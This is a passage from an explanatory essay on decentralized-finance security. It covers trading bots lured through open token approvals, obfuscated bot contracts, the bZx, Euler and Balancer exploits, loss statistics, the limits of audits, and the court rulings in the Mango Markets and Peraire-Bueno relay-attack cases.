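Each of the last trades added a tiny profit to B and 92.16 WETH to A. In a report cited by The Block, the developer banteg found 16 open approvals of about this size. The table shows their effect on the bot's WETH, excluding the small profits.

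| Open approvals | Balance, B | Others may take, A | Certain to keep, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,474.58 | 0 | 1,474.58 |
| 1 | 1,474.58 | 92.16 | 1,382.42 |
| 8 | 1,474.58 | 737.28 | 737.30 |
| 16 | 1,474.58 | 1,474.56 | 0.02 |

The bot made money on every trade, but the trades left behind permissions that put almost all of its money at risk. The bot never checked those permissions. A perfect simulation would not have changed this, because the bot really did finish each trade with more money.

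BlockSec points out that in thefts through approvals, many users have usually given approvals to a contract they have reason to trust, and a thief finds a fault in it. Here the bot instead gave approvals to contracts its owner knew nothing about, because doing so was a routine step in taking the next opportunity.

The bot's earlier profits were no evidence of safety either. Suppose one new market in a hundred is a trap, and that traps and honest markets both pay out on small trades. After fifty successful small trades, the chance that a market is a trap is still one in a hundred, because both kinds would have produced the same results. If a larger trade then earns $20 but leaves $160,000 open to theft, the expected loss is about $1,600. The trade is worth making only if fewer than about one market in 8,000 is a trap.

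In a repeated game, past cooperation can be a reason to trust a player, because defecting would mean losing the gains from later cooperation. Tit for tat depends on this. The attacker had no such gains to lose, since cooperating meant continuing to pay the bot. A counterfeit token also had no reputation to protect, and the attacker could make another for the price of some gas.

### Weaknesses in closed-source bots

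Most traders try to protect their bots by hiding how they work, because bots have been copying each other for years. They don't publish the source code, and some also *obfuscate* the bytecode, arranging it so that people and analysis tools struggle to follow it. Some obfuscation is accidental, because code written to save as much gas as possible can be just as hard to follow.

In *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) examined 6,554 closed-source bot contracts on Ethereum. Six of the ten busiest bots had obfuscated code. The researchers found that 1,046 of the contracts (16 per cent) had weaknesses that might let an outsider take the bot's tokens. They confirmed 394 of these by carrying out the theft on an offline copy of the blockchain, and sent warnings to the owners.

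In June 2025, a thief could have taken about $566,000 from the 394 contracts. Yang and colleagues' larger figure of $10.6 million assumes that a thief robbed each bot when its balance was highest. Both figures cover only seven major tokens, so the true amounts were probably somewhat greater.

Their counts also make it possible to compare obfuscated bots with the rest.

| | Obfuscated | Not obfuscated |
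|---|---|---|
| Bots examined | 770 | 5,784 |
| With a weakness | 245 (32%) | 801 (14%) |
| Known victims of an attack | 14 (1.8%) | 22 (0.4%) |

Obfuscated bots were more than twice as likely to have a weakness and almost five times as likely to have suffered an attack. Obfuscation may not be the cause, because it is more common among the busiest bots, which are probably more complicated and hold more money, giving thieves more reason to study them. But the figures give no sign that obfuscation kept thieves away. However well an owner hides a bot's code, the bot's past transactions remain public, and thieves can learn from them.

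Obfuscation can also hide a mistake from people who would have reported it. In 2024 a token called Destroyer Inu took 22 ether, about $51,000, from a heavily obfuscated bot. The bot's contract contained a well-known type of error. When Yang and colleagues ran a standard analysis tool on it, the tool reported a minor problem but missed the serious one because it couldn't follow the obfuscated code.

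Traders can keep their bots' code secret without losing trust, because they don't ask anyone to rely on the bots. A lending contract or an AMM needs deposits, so its owner has a reason to let depositors read the rules. About 85 per cent of Ethereum's 50,000 most active contracts have published source code. Owners who want to make a credible commitment therefore still use readable code, while traders who only want to beat others to a trade have moved away from it.

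### A cheap safeguard and 104 thefts

Yang and colleagues also searched 66 million transactions sent to these bots between January 2021 and May 2025, and found 104 past thefts that took about $2.76 million from 36 bots. The largest took 250 ether, or $636,000. Only three had been reported before, probably because a trader who loses money this way gains nothing by announcing it.

All 104 attacks defeated the same safeguard. A bot's contract is supposed to act only on its owner's instructions, and a simple way to enforce this is to check who sent the transaction. But one transaction can pass through many contracts. If the owner's bot tries to trade a bait token, the transaction runs the token's code, which can call the bot's contract to transfer out its money. The check passes because the owner sent the transaction. The bait was a token in 101 attacks and a pool in the other three.

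The count is a minimum because the search covered only one pattern. It leaves out, for example, Salmonella and the bait transactions that the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used against sandwich bots in 2023.

A safer check identifies the exact contract making the request. For an exchange like Uniswap's version 3, Yang and colleagues put the cost at 449 units of gas per check. A bot that sends 10,000 transactions a month would spend about 4.5 million units a month on this check, compared with 80,000 on the cheap one. At 20 billionths of an ether per unit and the ether price of June 2026, the difference is about $150 a month.

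For many bots, even that seemingly small cost may not have been worth paying. If a bot holds $100,000, the safer check pays for itself only if it prevents a total loss at least once in about 54 years. The known attacks hit about one bot in 180 over more than four years, a much lower rate. The check is clearly worth its cost for a bot that holds millions, though, and those are the bots a thief would choose. Owners who saved on gas while their bots held little may not have reconsidered when the balances grew.

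### What a test run can reveal

In program equilibrium theory, a simulation is reliable because a program's output depends only on the texts it receives and, in some versions, on random numbers. An Ethereum contract's behaviour can also depend on who calls it, which block the call is in and what its owner has changed since the simulation.

Salmonella treated its owner differently from everyone else. A bot could discover this by running the test under its own address, since it would then receive too few tokens in the simulation too. Many of the bait tokens that Yang and colleagues found each stored the address of a particular target and attacked only transactions from that address, so a researcher testing from any other address would have found nothing wrong.

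The wrappers of June 2026 also changed their behaviour over time. The switch worked only in the block where the attacker turned it on, so a bot that simulated the trade beforehand would probably have seen the wrapper take the tokens and use up the approval. When the trade ran, the wrapper behaved differently. More tests would not have helped, because the attacker chose when the behaviour would change.

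Reading the code would have worked better. The switch and the function that let the attacker withdraw other people's tokens were both in the public bytecode. Blockaid found that all 66 counterfeits shared identical code, so somebody who had studied one could have recognized the others. A program like FairBot would have found no proof of good behaviour and refused to trade. It would also have refused many legitimate tokens whose good behaviour it couldn't prove in time. Arbitrage opportunities may be gone in the next block, so a bot that waits for a proper review will lose most of them to faster bots.

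A bot can avoid this choice between speed and safety if it doesn't need to predict the other contract. Flash loans work this way, because the transaction fails unless the money is returned by the end. The bot could have ended each trade with a similar test of its balance and open approvals. The real transaction would have had to pass that test with the switch on, whatever the simulation had shown. With no approval left open, the wrapper's later behavior would not have mattered.

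### Safer permissions and what they cost

CertiK and BlockSec both trace the June 2026 loss to the missing test. BlockSec recommends that a bot confirm after each trade that the other contract has used up its approval, and cancel whatever remains. There is little reason not to do this, since the check and cancellation use only a little gas and don't exclude any honest token.

An approval can also expire automatically. OpenZeppelin (2025) describes a contract called Permit2, which offers permissions that last for a single transaction or for a set time. A single-transaction permission would have prevented the later sweep. A time limit would have helped less. Blockaid reports that the bot granted six approvals of 92.16 WETH each in its last trades, about six blocks before the theft. Even if every approval had expired after ten minutes, the attacker could still have used those six to take about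 553 WETH, or nearly $1 million.

A limit on the size of approvals is useful only if it covers all unfamiliar contracts together. If the bot had capped its approvals at 10 WETH per contract, the attacker could have made any number of counterfeits and collected 10 WETH from each. A cap of 10 WETH on open approvals to all unfamiliar contracts combined would have limited the bot's loss to 10 WETH, but it would also have prevented the bot from pursuing several large opportunities in unfamiliar tokens at once.

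The owner can also keep the money outside the contract. Yang and colleagues told the exchange service 1inch about a contract from which anyone could take tokens. The 1inch team replied that the contract held only small amounts left over from completed trades, so there was little to protect. An arbitrage bot can work the same way, using a flash loan for each trade and keeping almost nothing in its contract. A sandwich bot can't, because it buys and sells in separate transactions and a flash loan can't span both. It needs a large balance of its own, which makes it an especially attractive target.

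The most restrictive defence is an *allowlist*, a list of the tokens and contracts a bot may deal with. Blockaid argues that a firm with an allowlist, tight limits on approvals and a review of every new counterparty is much harder to bait than a bot that trades anything. It also sells a service that blocks approvals to contracts it has listed as malicious, and says it had flagged the counterfeits before the final theft. The reasoning is sound, but Blockaid has an interest in the conclusion and gives no figures on how often firms with allowlists lose money. Users of its service also have to trust it to flag new traps in time and not to block legitimate contracts by mistake.

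A narrower filter seems to have worked for a while. Yang and colleagues explain that bots' owners, after repeated attacks, could start checking that a token follows the common standard before trading it. Because this filter had made tokens safer, a more recent attacker used ordinary tokens and exploited a refund payment that nobody was filtering. The attacker offered a trading opportunity through a service that requires the winning bot to pay a refund to whoever supplied the opportunity, and gave the address of a malicious contract for the refund. When the bot paid, that contract called the bot's contract and took its tokens.

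An allowlist would block that attack too if it covered every address a bot pays, but somebody would have to decide in advance which unfamiliar addresses to accept, as with a list of approved programs for CliqueBot. If most bots traded only in established tokens, prices in new AMM pools would stay wrong for longer, and honest newcomers would have to get onto the lists before their markets worked well. People who buy new tokens would gain some protection, because a sandwich bot that doesn't trade unfamiliar tokens can't sandwich anyone who buys them.

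## Exploits of contracts built on other contracts

A bot's owner can limit which contracts the bot deals with, but a lending contract or an AMM normally has to accept calls from anyone. A developer can write a new contract that calls existing ones without their owners' permission. This property, called *composability*, lets a liquidation bot use a flash loan, a lending contract and an AMM in one transaction, even if unrelated teams wrote the three contracts.

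A contract that calls other contracts can work as promised only if they behave as its author expected. Suppose a savings contract relies on three others, and each of the four has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. A depositor who has studied only the savings contract has examined about a quarter of the risk. In April 2026 a weakness in KelpDAO's bridge left Aave with bad debt, although Aave's own contracts ran as written.

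### False prices and faulty rules

Some contracts fail because they rely on a price or balance that someone else can briefly change. If a trader spends 200,000 USDC in the AMM pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC described earlier, the pool is left with 50 ETH and 400,000 USDC, and its price rises from 2,000 to 8,000 USDC per ETH. The pool is working correctly, but suppose a lending contract uses its current price to value collateral and lends up to 80 per cent of that value. Against 10 ETH, worth $20,000 elsewhere, it would now lend $64,000 instead of $16,000. A borrower who never repays leaves the lenders $44,000 short. Moving the price takes a lot of money, but only briefly, and anyone can borrow it through a flash loan.

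Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Price is Only the Symptom*, call this *economic-state manipulation*. It occurs when someone can break a condition the contract depends on, the contract executes anyway, and the result differs materially from that of an honest run. In the example, the condition is that the pool's price is close to the market's, and the difference is $48,000 of extra lending. They collected 276 such attacks that took place between October 2020 and March 2026, with total losses of $524 million. In many of them, the attacker distorted a contract's internal accounts or a pool's recorded balances, which then produced the false price.

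Other contracts run exactly as written but fail because their developers misjudged what the rules would allow. Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the example of Euler, a lending system that was solvent at 08:56 UTC on 13 March 2023 and $197 million short four minutes later. They found none of the common programming errors in its code. In their view, the code did what its developers intended, but the intention was mistaken. An attacker could extract money by combining a flash loan, a discount for liquidators and an auxiliary function that lacked a check.

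### bZx, February 2020

One of the first attacks of this kind hit bZx, which ran the lending platform Fulcrum, about a month after Aave's first flash loan. On 15 February 2020 an attacker made 1,193.69 ether, about $350,000, in a transaction that cost $132.36 in fees. According to Hacking Distributed's *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020), the attacker could have made more than $829,500 by choosing better amounts.

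The attacker used bZx to place a large trade in a Uniswap market too small to absorb it, which left bZx with a loan that its collateral did not cover. The code contained a check that should have stopped such a trade. OpenZeppelin (2020) explains that the check applied only to loans with too little collateral, and that the code wrongly classed this one as having excess collateral. According to Quantstamp's *Market Dynamics of the 1st bZx Hack*, the mistake alone would not have been enough, because the attacker also had to move the market.

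A second attack, on 18 February, made about $600,000. This time bZx's assumption about prices failed. The protocol valued collateral at its price on decentralized exchanges, and the attacker briefly inflated the price of sUSD, a dollar stablecoin. bZx again had a safeguard, a check on the spread between prices, but the attacker got around it. Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* points out that the flash loans in both attacks worked as intended.

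After the first attack, bZx shut Fulcrum down with a master key, which CoinDesk's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About the DeFi Flash Loan Attack* calls "decidedly non-decentralized". So Fulcrum's lenders had been relying on the company as well as the code. Reading the code might also have falsely reassured them, because it contained a safeguard against each attack.

### Balancer, November 2025

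Unlike the bZx contracts, which were fairly new when they failed, Balancer's had been public for four years. On 3 November 2025, attackers emptied many of the pools in version 2 of Balancer, an AMM exchange, on nine blockchains. Bloomberg Law's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported an estimate of $128 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the loss at over $125 million, including losses from copies of Balancer, and says about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

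The fault was in how the code rounded numbers. Ethereum contracts calculate in whole numbers, so they have to drop fractions or round them up. A careful developer makes sure the customer never gains from this, but in the affected pools one calculation always rounded down, even when that favoured the trader. Dropping 0.9 from 1,000,000.9 makes no practical difference, but dropping it from 9.9 loses 9 per cent. The fault was therefore worth exploiting only when the amounts in a pool were tiny, and the attackers found a way to shrink them.

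Four audit firms had reviewed parts of Balancer's code. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, cite a comment in the early code that this rounding caused no error unless somebody replaced a certain function. New pool types added in September 2021 replaced that function. OpenZeppelin's second audit ended that month and covered only changes to the older pools.

Another of the firms, Trail of Bits, came closer to identifying the problem. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the firm's auditors noticed the rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021. They could not tell whether anyone could exploit it, so they recorded its severity as undetermined. In September 2022 they reviewed the pools that later failed, but the shared mathematical code was outside the agreed scope. Both firms have reputations to defend,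 but they published their original reports, so anyone can check what each audit covered.

Other exchanges had copied Balancer's code, including its fault. BlockSec found that other attackers repeated the exploit across blockchains within minutes. Repeating an attack used to take longer. After an attacker took $45 million from PancakeBunny, an investment service, in May 2021, similar attacks took about two weeks to hit three of its imitators, according to *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022). Copied code also undermines the earlier calculation's assumption that failures are independent, so a depositor who spreads money over four exchanges with the same code has hardly reduced the risk.

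Much of the recovered money came back because somebody could still override a contract. StakeWise, which issued some of the stolen tokens, had an emergency group of seven keyholders. Elem and Talmon describe how the group destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements to an address that StakeWise's community controlled. This recovered about $19.7 million.

Balancer's newer version did not have the fault and kept running, but the company behind the exchange closed in March, according to The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026). In *On the Future of Balancer*, co-founder Martinelli wrote that the theft had created "real and ongoing legal exposure" and that the company had no revenue of its own to cover it.

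### Losses by cause

Failures like these are common, but they account for less of the money lost than stolen keys do. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) sorted 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026 by their main cause. The incidents cost $7.76 billion in total.

| Main cause | Incidents | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | $1,894 million | 24.4% |
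| Phishing and other deception | 12 | $1,511 million | 19.5% |
| Faulty access control | 30 | $994 million | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | 43 | $666 million | 8.6% |
| Errors in a contract's rules | 37 | $298 million | 3.8% |
| Arithmetic errors | 7 | $288 million | 3.7% |
| Flash-loan attacks | 5 | $266 million | 3.4% |
| Everything else | 39 | $1,847 million | 23.8% |

Price manipulation, faulty rules, arithmetic errors and flash-loan attacks most resemble the failures at bZx, Euler and Balancer. They make up 42 per cent of the incidents and 20 per cent of the losses. The shares of losses depend heavily on a few very large thefts. In February 2025, thieves tricked the keyholders of the exchange Bybit into approving a disguised change to a wallet contract, and took about $1.4 billion. That was 18 per cent of all losses in the period and about three fifths of those in 2025.

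Losses in the first half of 2026 were similarly uneven. In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) counted 135 incidents with losses of $940 million. The median loss was $413,000, but two thefts, from KelpDAO and the derivatives exchange Drift, accounted for 61 per cent of the total. In both, the attackers began outside the contracts, by compromising a verifier's systems in the KelpDAO theft and the keyholders' authority in the Drift theft.

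Rezaei and colleagues examined 50 of the most severe thefts from 2022 to early 2025 that involved a fault in a contract. They traced 28 per cent to ordinary programming errors, 24 per cent to flawed designs, and 24 per cent to mistakes in upgrades or governance. The remaining 24 per cent began with something outside the contract that it relied on.

### What audits, proofs and bounties prevented

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that audits help. They looked for attacks up to April 2022 on projects on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited projects (4.1 per cent) and 33 of the 213 others (15.5 per cent). Zhou and colleagues call this a rough approximation because only 56 projects were attacked. Teams that pay for an audit may also be more careful in other ways, which would make audits look more effective than they are.

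In a separate statistical model, Zhou and colleagues found no strong evidence that preventive measures, including audits, reduced the harm from an attack. This doesn't contradict the comparison, because the model covered only projects that had been attacked. It could measure whether audits reduced losses, but not whether they made attacks less common.

Later studies mostly report how many victims had been audited, and their figures differ. Beyer reports that audited projects accounted for 48 per cent of incidents and 55 per cent of losses. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, cites 20 per cent of hacked projects and 10.8 per cent of losses. The figures depend heavily on whether a project counts as audited when only part of it was. Neither pair measures how well audits work, because that also requires knowing how much money in audited contracts stayed safe. If audited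 contracts held 90 per cent of all the money and suffered half the losses, a dollar in them would still be nine times less likely to be lost than a dollar elsewhere.

It is more useful to ask whether an audit had covered the part that failed. Gattermayer and colleagues found earlier public audits for 68 of their 135 incidents. In 46 of the 68, the attack was outside the scope of every audit they found. In 20, it was within the scope of at least one, and the other two were unclear. The closest relevant audit in the 20 cases was typically 18 months old. Incidents outside the audits' scope accounted for 94 per cent of the losses among the 68, or 72 per cent without KelpDAO and Drift.

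Two of the three researchers work for ack3, which sells reviews that cover more than the agreed code, so the result suits its business. But Beyer, who also works for an audit firm, reaches much the same conclusion from other data and calls audits "narrowly effective but broadly incomplete".

Audit firms also point to the faults they have found before code went into use. Brener and colleagues report more than 700 serious ones found by OpenZeppelin alone. Such a number is hard to turn into money saved, since many faults are never exploited. Beyer cites an earlier study in which attackers had exploited fewer than 2 per cent of the 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable.

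*Formal verification* goes further than an audit by proving mathematically that code satisfies a stated property. *ESBMC* argues that it protects contracts better than audits alone, but the loss figures it cites compare audited projects with unaudited ones, not with verified ones. Trail of Bits recommends formal verification together with automated tests on large numbers of inputs, but does not estimate how many losses either has prevented.

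A proof also covers only the property someone thought to state, which limits the proof-based programs described earlier. A proof that Euler's code followed its rules would not have shown that the rules were unsafe. For Balancer, the obvious property to prove was that rounding always favours the pool. Trail of Bits warns that this is no longer enough, because a user can combine several operations that each look harmless. Tools that search for known patterns have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues tested seven of them on real attacks, and the best detected 50.4 per cent of the attacks.

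Bounties pay outsiders to report a fault or rescue money during an attack. Before the November 2025 attacks, Balancer had promised rescuers 10 per cent of what they returned, up to $1 million per rescue, if they identified themselves and handed over everything first. In *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, Xeonus and 0xDanko list $3.9 million from six outside rescuers, about 3 per cent of what attackers took. The largest rescue saved $2.7 million, and the paper proposes a reward of about $268,000 for it. Three rescuers returned about $49,000 between them and gave up the reward by not identifying themselves. Security specialists working with Balancer rescued another $4.1 million. The terms may have encouraged some of these rescues, but a reward of $1 million was unlikely to persuade a thief who could take $100 million to return it.

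### Whether open code becomes safer with time

Many users trust old contracts more than new ones because friendly readers have had time to report faults and thieves have had time to look for them, apparently without success. Some evidence suggests that friendly readers do help. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis found that thieves took at least $36.7 million in six months from contracts whose source code was unpublished, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* adds that many bounty programmes exclude such contracts, so researchers have little reason to study them. But about $26 million of the total came from a single victim, Truebit, and the total doesn't show whether contracts with unpublished code lose more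 than those with published code that hold the same amount of money.

The evidence on age suggests that older contracts are not safer. CertiK counted 73 attacks in the first half of 2026 on faulty code that had been in use for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025, according to LCX. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) describes a run of thefts from older projects, including Ribbon Finance, Rari Capital and Yearn. Some increase is expected because there are more old contracts each year. Truebit's code was more than five years old, but its source was unpublished, so the case shows only that age alone does not make code safe. Balancer is a better test because its code was old, readable and repeatedly audited.

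A quiet period is evidence only against the faults that attackers were looking for at the time. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 few people considered rounding errors a serious risk. Thieves had easier targets, such as keys and badly protected functions. As those became scarcer, they turned to arithmetic errors, and in 2023 they used a rounding fault to empty the lending service Hundred Finance. Thieves then robbed other services through the same fault, including Sonne Finance in 2024, although it was public by then. AI systems have probably made it easier since then to search old code for faults. Although Balancer's four quiet years were good evidence against the faults thieves were looking for in 2021, they were weak evidence against the one used in 2025.

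### "Code is law" in the Mango Markets case

Some traders argue that "code is law", meaning that nobody can steal from a contract by using it, because the code is the whole agreement and anything it permits is allowed. Most of the Ethereum community rejected this view in 2016 when it reversed the theft from The DAO, but an American court later considered a version of it in the case of Avraham Eisenberg.

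In October 2022 Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, the token of the trading platform Mango Markets, partly by trading on other exchanges. This inflated the value of his position on Mango Markets, and he borrowed about $110 million against it. His lawyers called this a "successful, legal trading strategy" that the platform's code had allowed, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

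On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, which required a false statement that mattered to the victim. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had made one by "borrowing" money he did not intend to repay, but the judge held that the platform's button could have been labelled with any word. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* explains that the platform had no rules or promises that gave the word a legal meaning.

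The judge vacated the two commodities convictions for a different reason, unrelated to code. Prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the charges' links to New York as a vendor's staff in Manhattan, who had helped detect the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie, who had tried to withdraw tokens. Neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes. TRM Labs notes that the judge did find enough evidence of a manipulative device. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the ruling let prosecutors decide whether to retry the two charges.

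The ruling therefore supports "code is law" only in part. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), what a platform's code allows can help determine whether conduct there is fraudulent, because it shapes what users expect of one another. The court did not accept what the code allowed as a defence for moving prices on other exchanges. The defence is therefore weakest against a charge of price manipulation, because the attacker usually interferes with a market that the victim's code does not govern. A fraud charge might also be more likely to succeed if the platform had written rules against manipulation, though its users would then be relying on a court as well as on the code.

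### Committing to a mistake

If nobody can change a contract's code, its owner is bound by the mistakes in it as well as the promises. A player who submits a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma knows every action the opponent can take, but a contract's author does not, because strangers can later publish contracts that give its users new abilities. In 2019 a developer could reasonably assume that few people had the money to move a large market. Flash loans made that assumption false even though the developer's code stayed the same, and a developer who had given up the power to change the contract could not respond.

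An attacker reading public code also has an easier task than a depositor. The depositor needs to know that the contract will behave well in all circumstances, while the attacker needs to find only one in which it doesn't, and can test each idea on a private copy of the blockchain. Defenders can sometimes read the attacker's code before the theft. Zhou and colleagues found that in 56 per cent of the attacks they studied, some time passed between the publication of the attacker's contract and the theft, but in 2022 they knew of no tool that could use this time to stop an attack. Depositors also have to decide whether to trust a contract, but the contract doesn't screen its callers, so the people who emptied Balancer's pools needed no reputation, deposit or history with the exchange.

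## Who orders the transactions, and whether they keep their word

A contract's promise takes effect only when a transaction that calls the contract gets into a block. Until then, other people can leave the transaction out, copy it, or run others before or after it, and nothing in the contract can stop them. Since the open fee bidding of 2018, most bots have switched from announcing their transactions publicly to sending them privately to the few companies that assemble blocks. This hides a bot's transactions from its rivals, but its operator has to trust those companies and everyone who handles the block after them.

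### From a bot's bundle to a finished block

Most Ethereum validators let others, called builders, fill their blocks through MEV-Boost, a free program that Flashbots introduced in 2022. In a sandwich trade, for example, a bot sends a builder a *bundle*, a list containing its own purchase, the victim's purchase and its own sale, and offers a payment for including it. These are three separate transactions, and each one's signature covers what it does but not its place in the block. The bot therefore relies on the builder to run all three in the right order or none at all.

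The builder combines many bundles and ordinary transactions into the most valuable block it can. It competes with other builders by offering the validator a payment to choose its block.

Neither the builder nor the validator can safely go first. If the builder showed its block to the validator, the validator could copy the best trades and pay nothing. If the validator committed to the block first, the builder might never deliver it. The builder therefore gives the full block to a relay, which shows the validator only the offer and the block's *header*, a short summary that includes a fingerprint of the contents. The validator signs the header that comes with the best offer, and the relay then releases the block. Flashbots describes this as a commit-and-reveal scheme, because the validator commits to a block before seeing its contents. Small validators benefit too, since builders can sell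 to them without knowing or trusting them.

| Party | What it can see | How it could cheat | What discourages this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Every bundle it receives | Copy a bundle, break it up or leave it out | Bots may take their business elsewhere, and some builders use hardware that hides the bundles from them |
| Relay | The whole block before anyone signs | Leak the contents or fail to release the block | Builders and validators may stop using it |
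| Validator | Only the header until it has signed | Sign a second block after seeing the contents of the first | It forfeits part of its deposit and has to get the second block accepted |

The network itself enforces only the validator's penalty. Builders and relays can lose customers if they cheat, but only if the customers find out.

### The attack of April 2023

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a way to see a block's contents without binding themselves to it. ForkLog reports that they put 529.5 ether, about $880,000, into 16 validators. Validators take turns proposing blocks, so running 16 gave the brothers more chances to propose one.

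*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they prepared eight bait transactions for one of these turns. The baits were swaps with no limit on slippage, so a sandwich bot could push the price by any amount before the bait ran. Several bots committed large sums and sent their bundles to a builder, which put them into a block and passed the block to a relay called Ultra Sound.

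The brothers' validator then signed a header with two fields set to zero. One should have identified the previous block, and the other should have identified the state of the blockchain after the new block. The relay checked that the signature was correct, but not that the header was valid. It tried to publish the block, and other computers rejected it, but the relay still sent the block's contents to the validator.

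The validator could now build a different block from the bots' signed transactions. It kept their purchases but broke up the rest of their sandwich trades, and it sold where the bots expected the bait transaction to buy.

The earlier AMM pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC shows why this was profitable. Suppose a bot spends 200,000 USDC on the first step of a sandwich. It receives 50 ETH, worth $100,000 elsewhere, and expects to sell them back at a profit after the victim's purchase. Instead, the validator sells 50 ETH of its own into the pool and receives 200,000 USDC. The pool is back where it started, the bot has lost $100,000 and the validator has gained $100,000. The real trades were more extreme. Chowdhary describes one from the trial in which a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

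A better contract would not have fully protected the bots, because a contract can't make a purchase depend on a transaction that comes later in the block.

Prosecutors put the loss at about $25 million, while Flashbots estimated it at about $20 million. The validator's deposit was far too small to discourage the attack. Sigma Prime, a security firm, puts the usual penalty for signing two blocks at about one ether. That was worth some $1,700 at the price the brothers paid for their validators, or at most one ten-thousandth of what they took.

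The faulty relay code was public, and most MEV-Boost relays had the same weakness. Relays began installing a fix about eleven and a half hours after the attack. A fixed relay gives the validator a block's contents only after successfully publishing the block. A dishonest validator can still sign a second block then, but the first has a head start in spreading across the network.

The same day, Flashbots and the operators of Ultra Sound noticed another way to cheat. A validator with two turns in a row could request a block's contents too late in the first turn for the block to be added to the chain, then use what it had learned in the second. Relays began refusing requests that came more than two seconds into a turn. Some honest validators then missed their turns because they were slow, so the relays extended the limit to three seconds. Flashbots acknowledged that a relay cannot tell a slow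 honest validator from a dishonest one.

### What the court decided

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024, in the first American criminal case of its kind. They brought no general charge of taking other people's money, so the case depended mainly on *wire fraud*, which requires a false statement that matters to the person it deceives. Prosecutors therefore had to identify such a statement in a series of valid transactions.

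Prosecutors argued that it was deceptive to switch the bait from a purchase to a sale, and to use an invalid signature to obtain the block's contents, DL News reports. The defence replied that nothing in the bait transactions "made a promise about that relative order". Prosecutors also relied on an "honest validator" theory, under which anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to follow the network's rules. Coin Center, a group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, objected in *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that Coin Center's Peter Van Valkenburgh worried the theory would let the government write a code of conduct for validators.

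The jury could not agree. Jurors wrote to the judge, "Some cried. Many have not slept," in a note quoted at the start of Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*. The judge declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. She found that prosecutors had not proved any false statement that mattered. The zeros in the header were false, but Chowdhary quotes her finding that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never looked at those fields. The money-laundering count required proceeds of fraud, so it failed too.

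The zeros caused other computers to reject the relay's block, which left the brothers' replacement without a competitor. Flashbots considers this an essential part of the attack. The computers rejected the block because their programs correctly identified the header as invalid, so the zeros did not deceive them either. This supports the judge's conclusion that the zeros were not a fraudulent statement.

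Clarke also relied on Ethereum being "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use." She compared the case with Eisenberg's, in which the platform's lack of rules had also undermined the fraud charge. She accepted that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but did not think this made it fraud.

Clarke ruled only on whether the evidence at this trial could support these charges, a narrower question than some headlines suggested. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying she was not asking whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". The case is closed and there will be no retrial, but the ruling doesn't make such attacks legal in general or settle whether the bots' owners could sue. A prosecutor might succeed in another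 case if a relay had read and relied on a false statement, or if a validator had agreed to written rules while secretly intending to break them.

For now, a builder that deals with an unknown validator shouldn't count on fraud law to enforce behavior that the software was only designed to encourage. The relay was supposed to keep a block secret until the validator was bound, but it didn't, because the code did not do what its designers intended, much as happened at bZx.

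### Whether builders copy their customers

The builder acts before the relay and sees more, because it receives every bot's bundle separately. It could replace the winning bot's transaction with a copy that pays the builder instead. In *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, Adadurov and colleagues work out when this would be profitable.

In the model, an opportunity is worth v to the bot that finds it, and the builder could capture a share γ of that value by copying the trade. The bot bids b. If the builder copies the trade, it drops the bot's transaction and the bot pays nothing, so copying is profitable only if γv is greater than b.

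A bot can protect itself by bidding γv, which leaves the builder nothing to gain. Otherwise it can bid what competition with other bots requires and risk being copied. If ε is the chance that the builder copies when it would profit, the safe bid is better when

ε > (γv − b) / (v − b).

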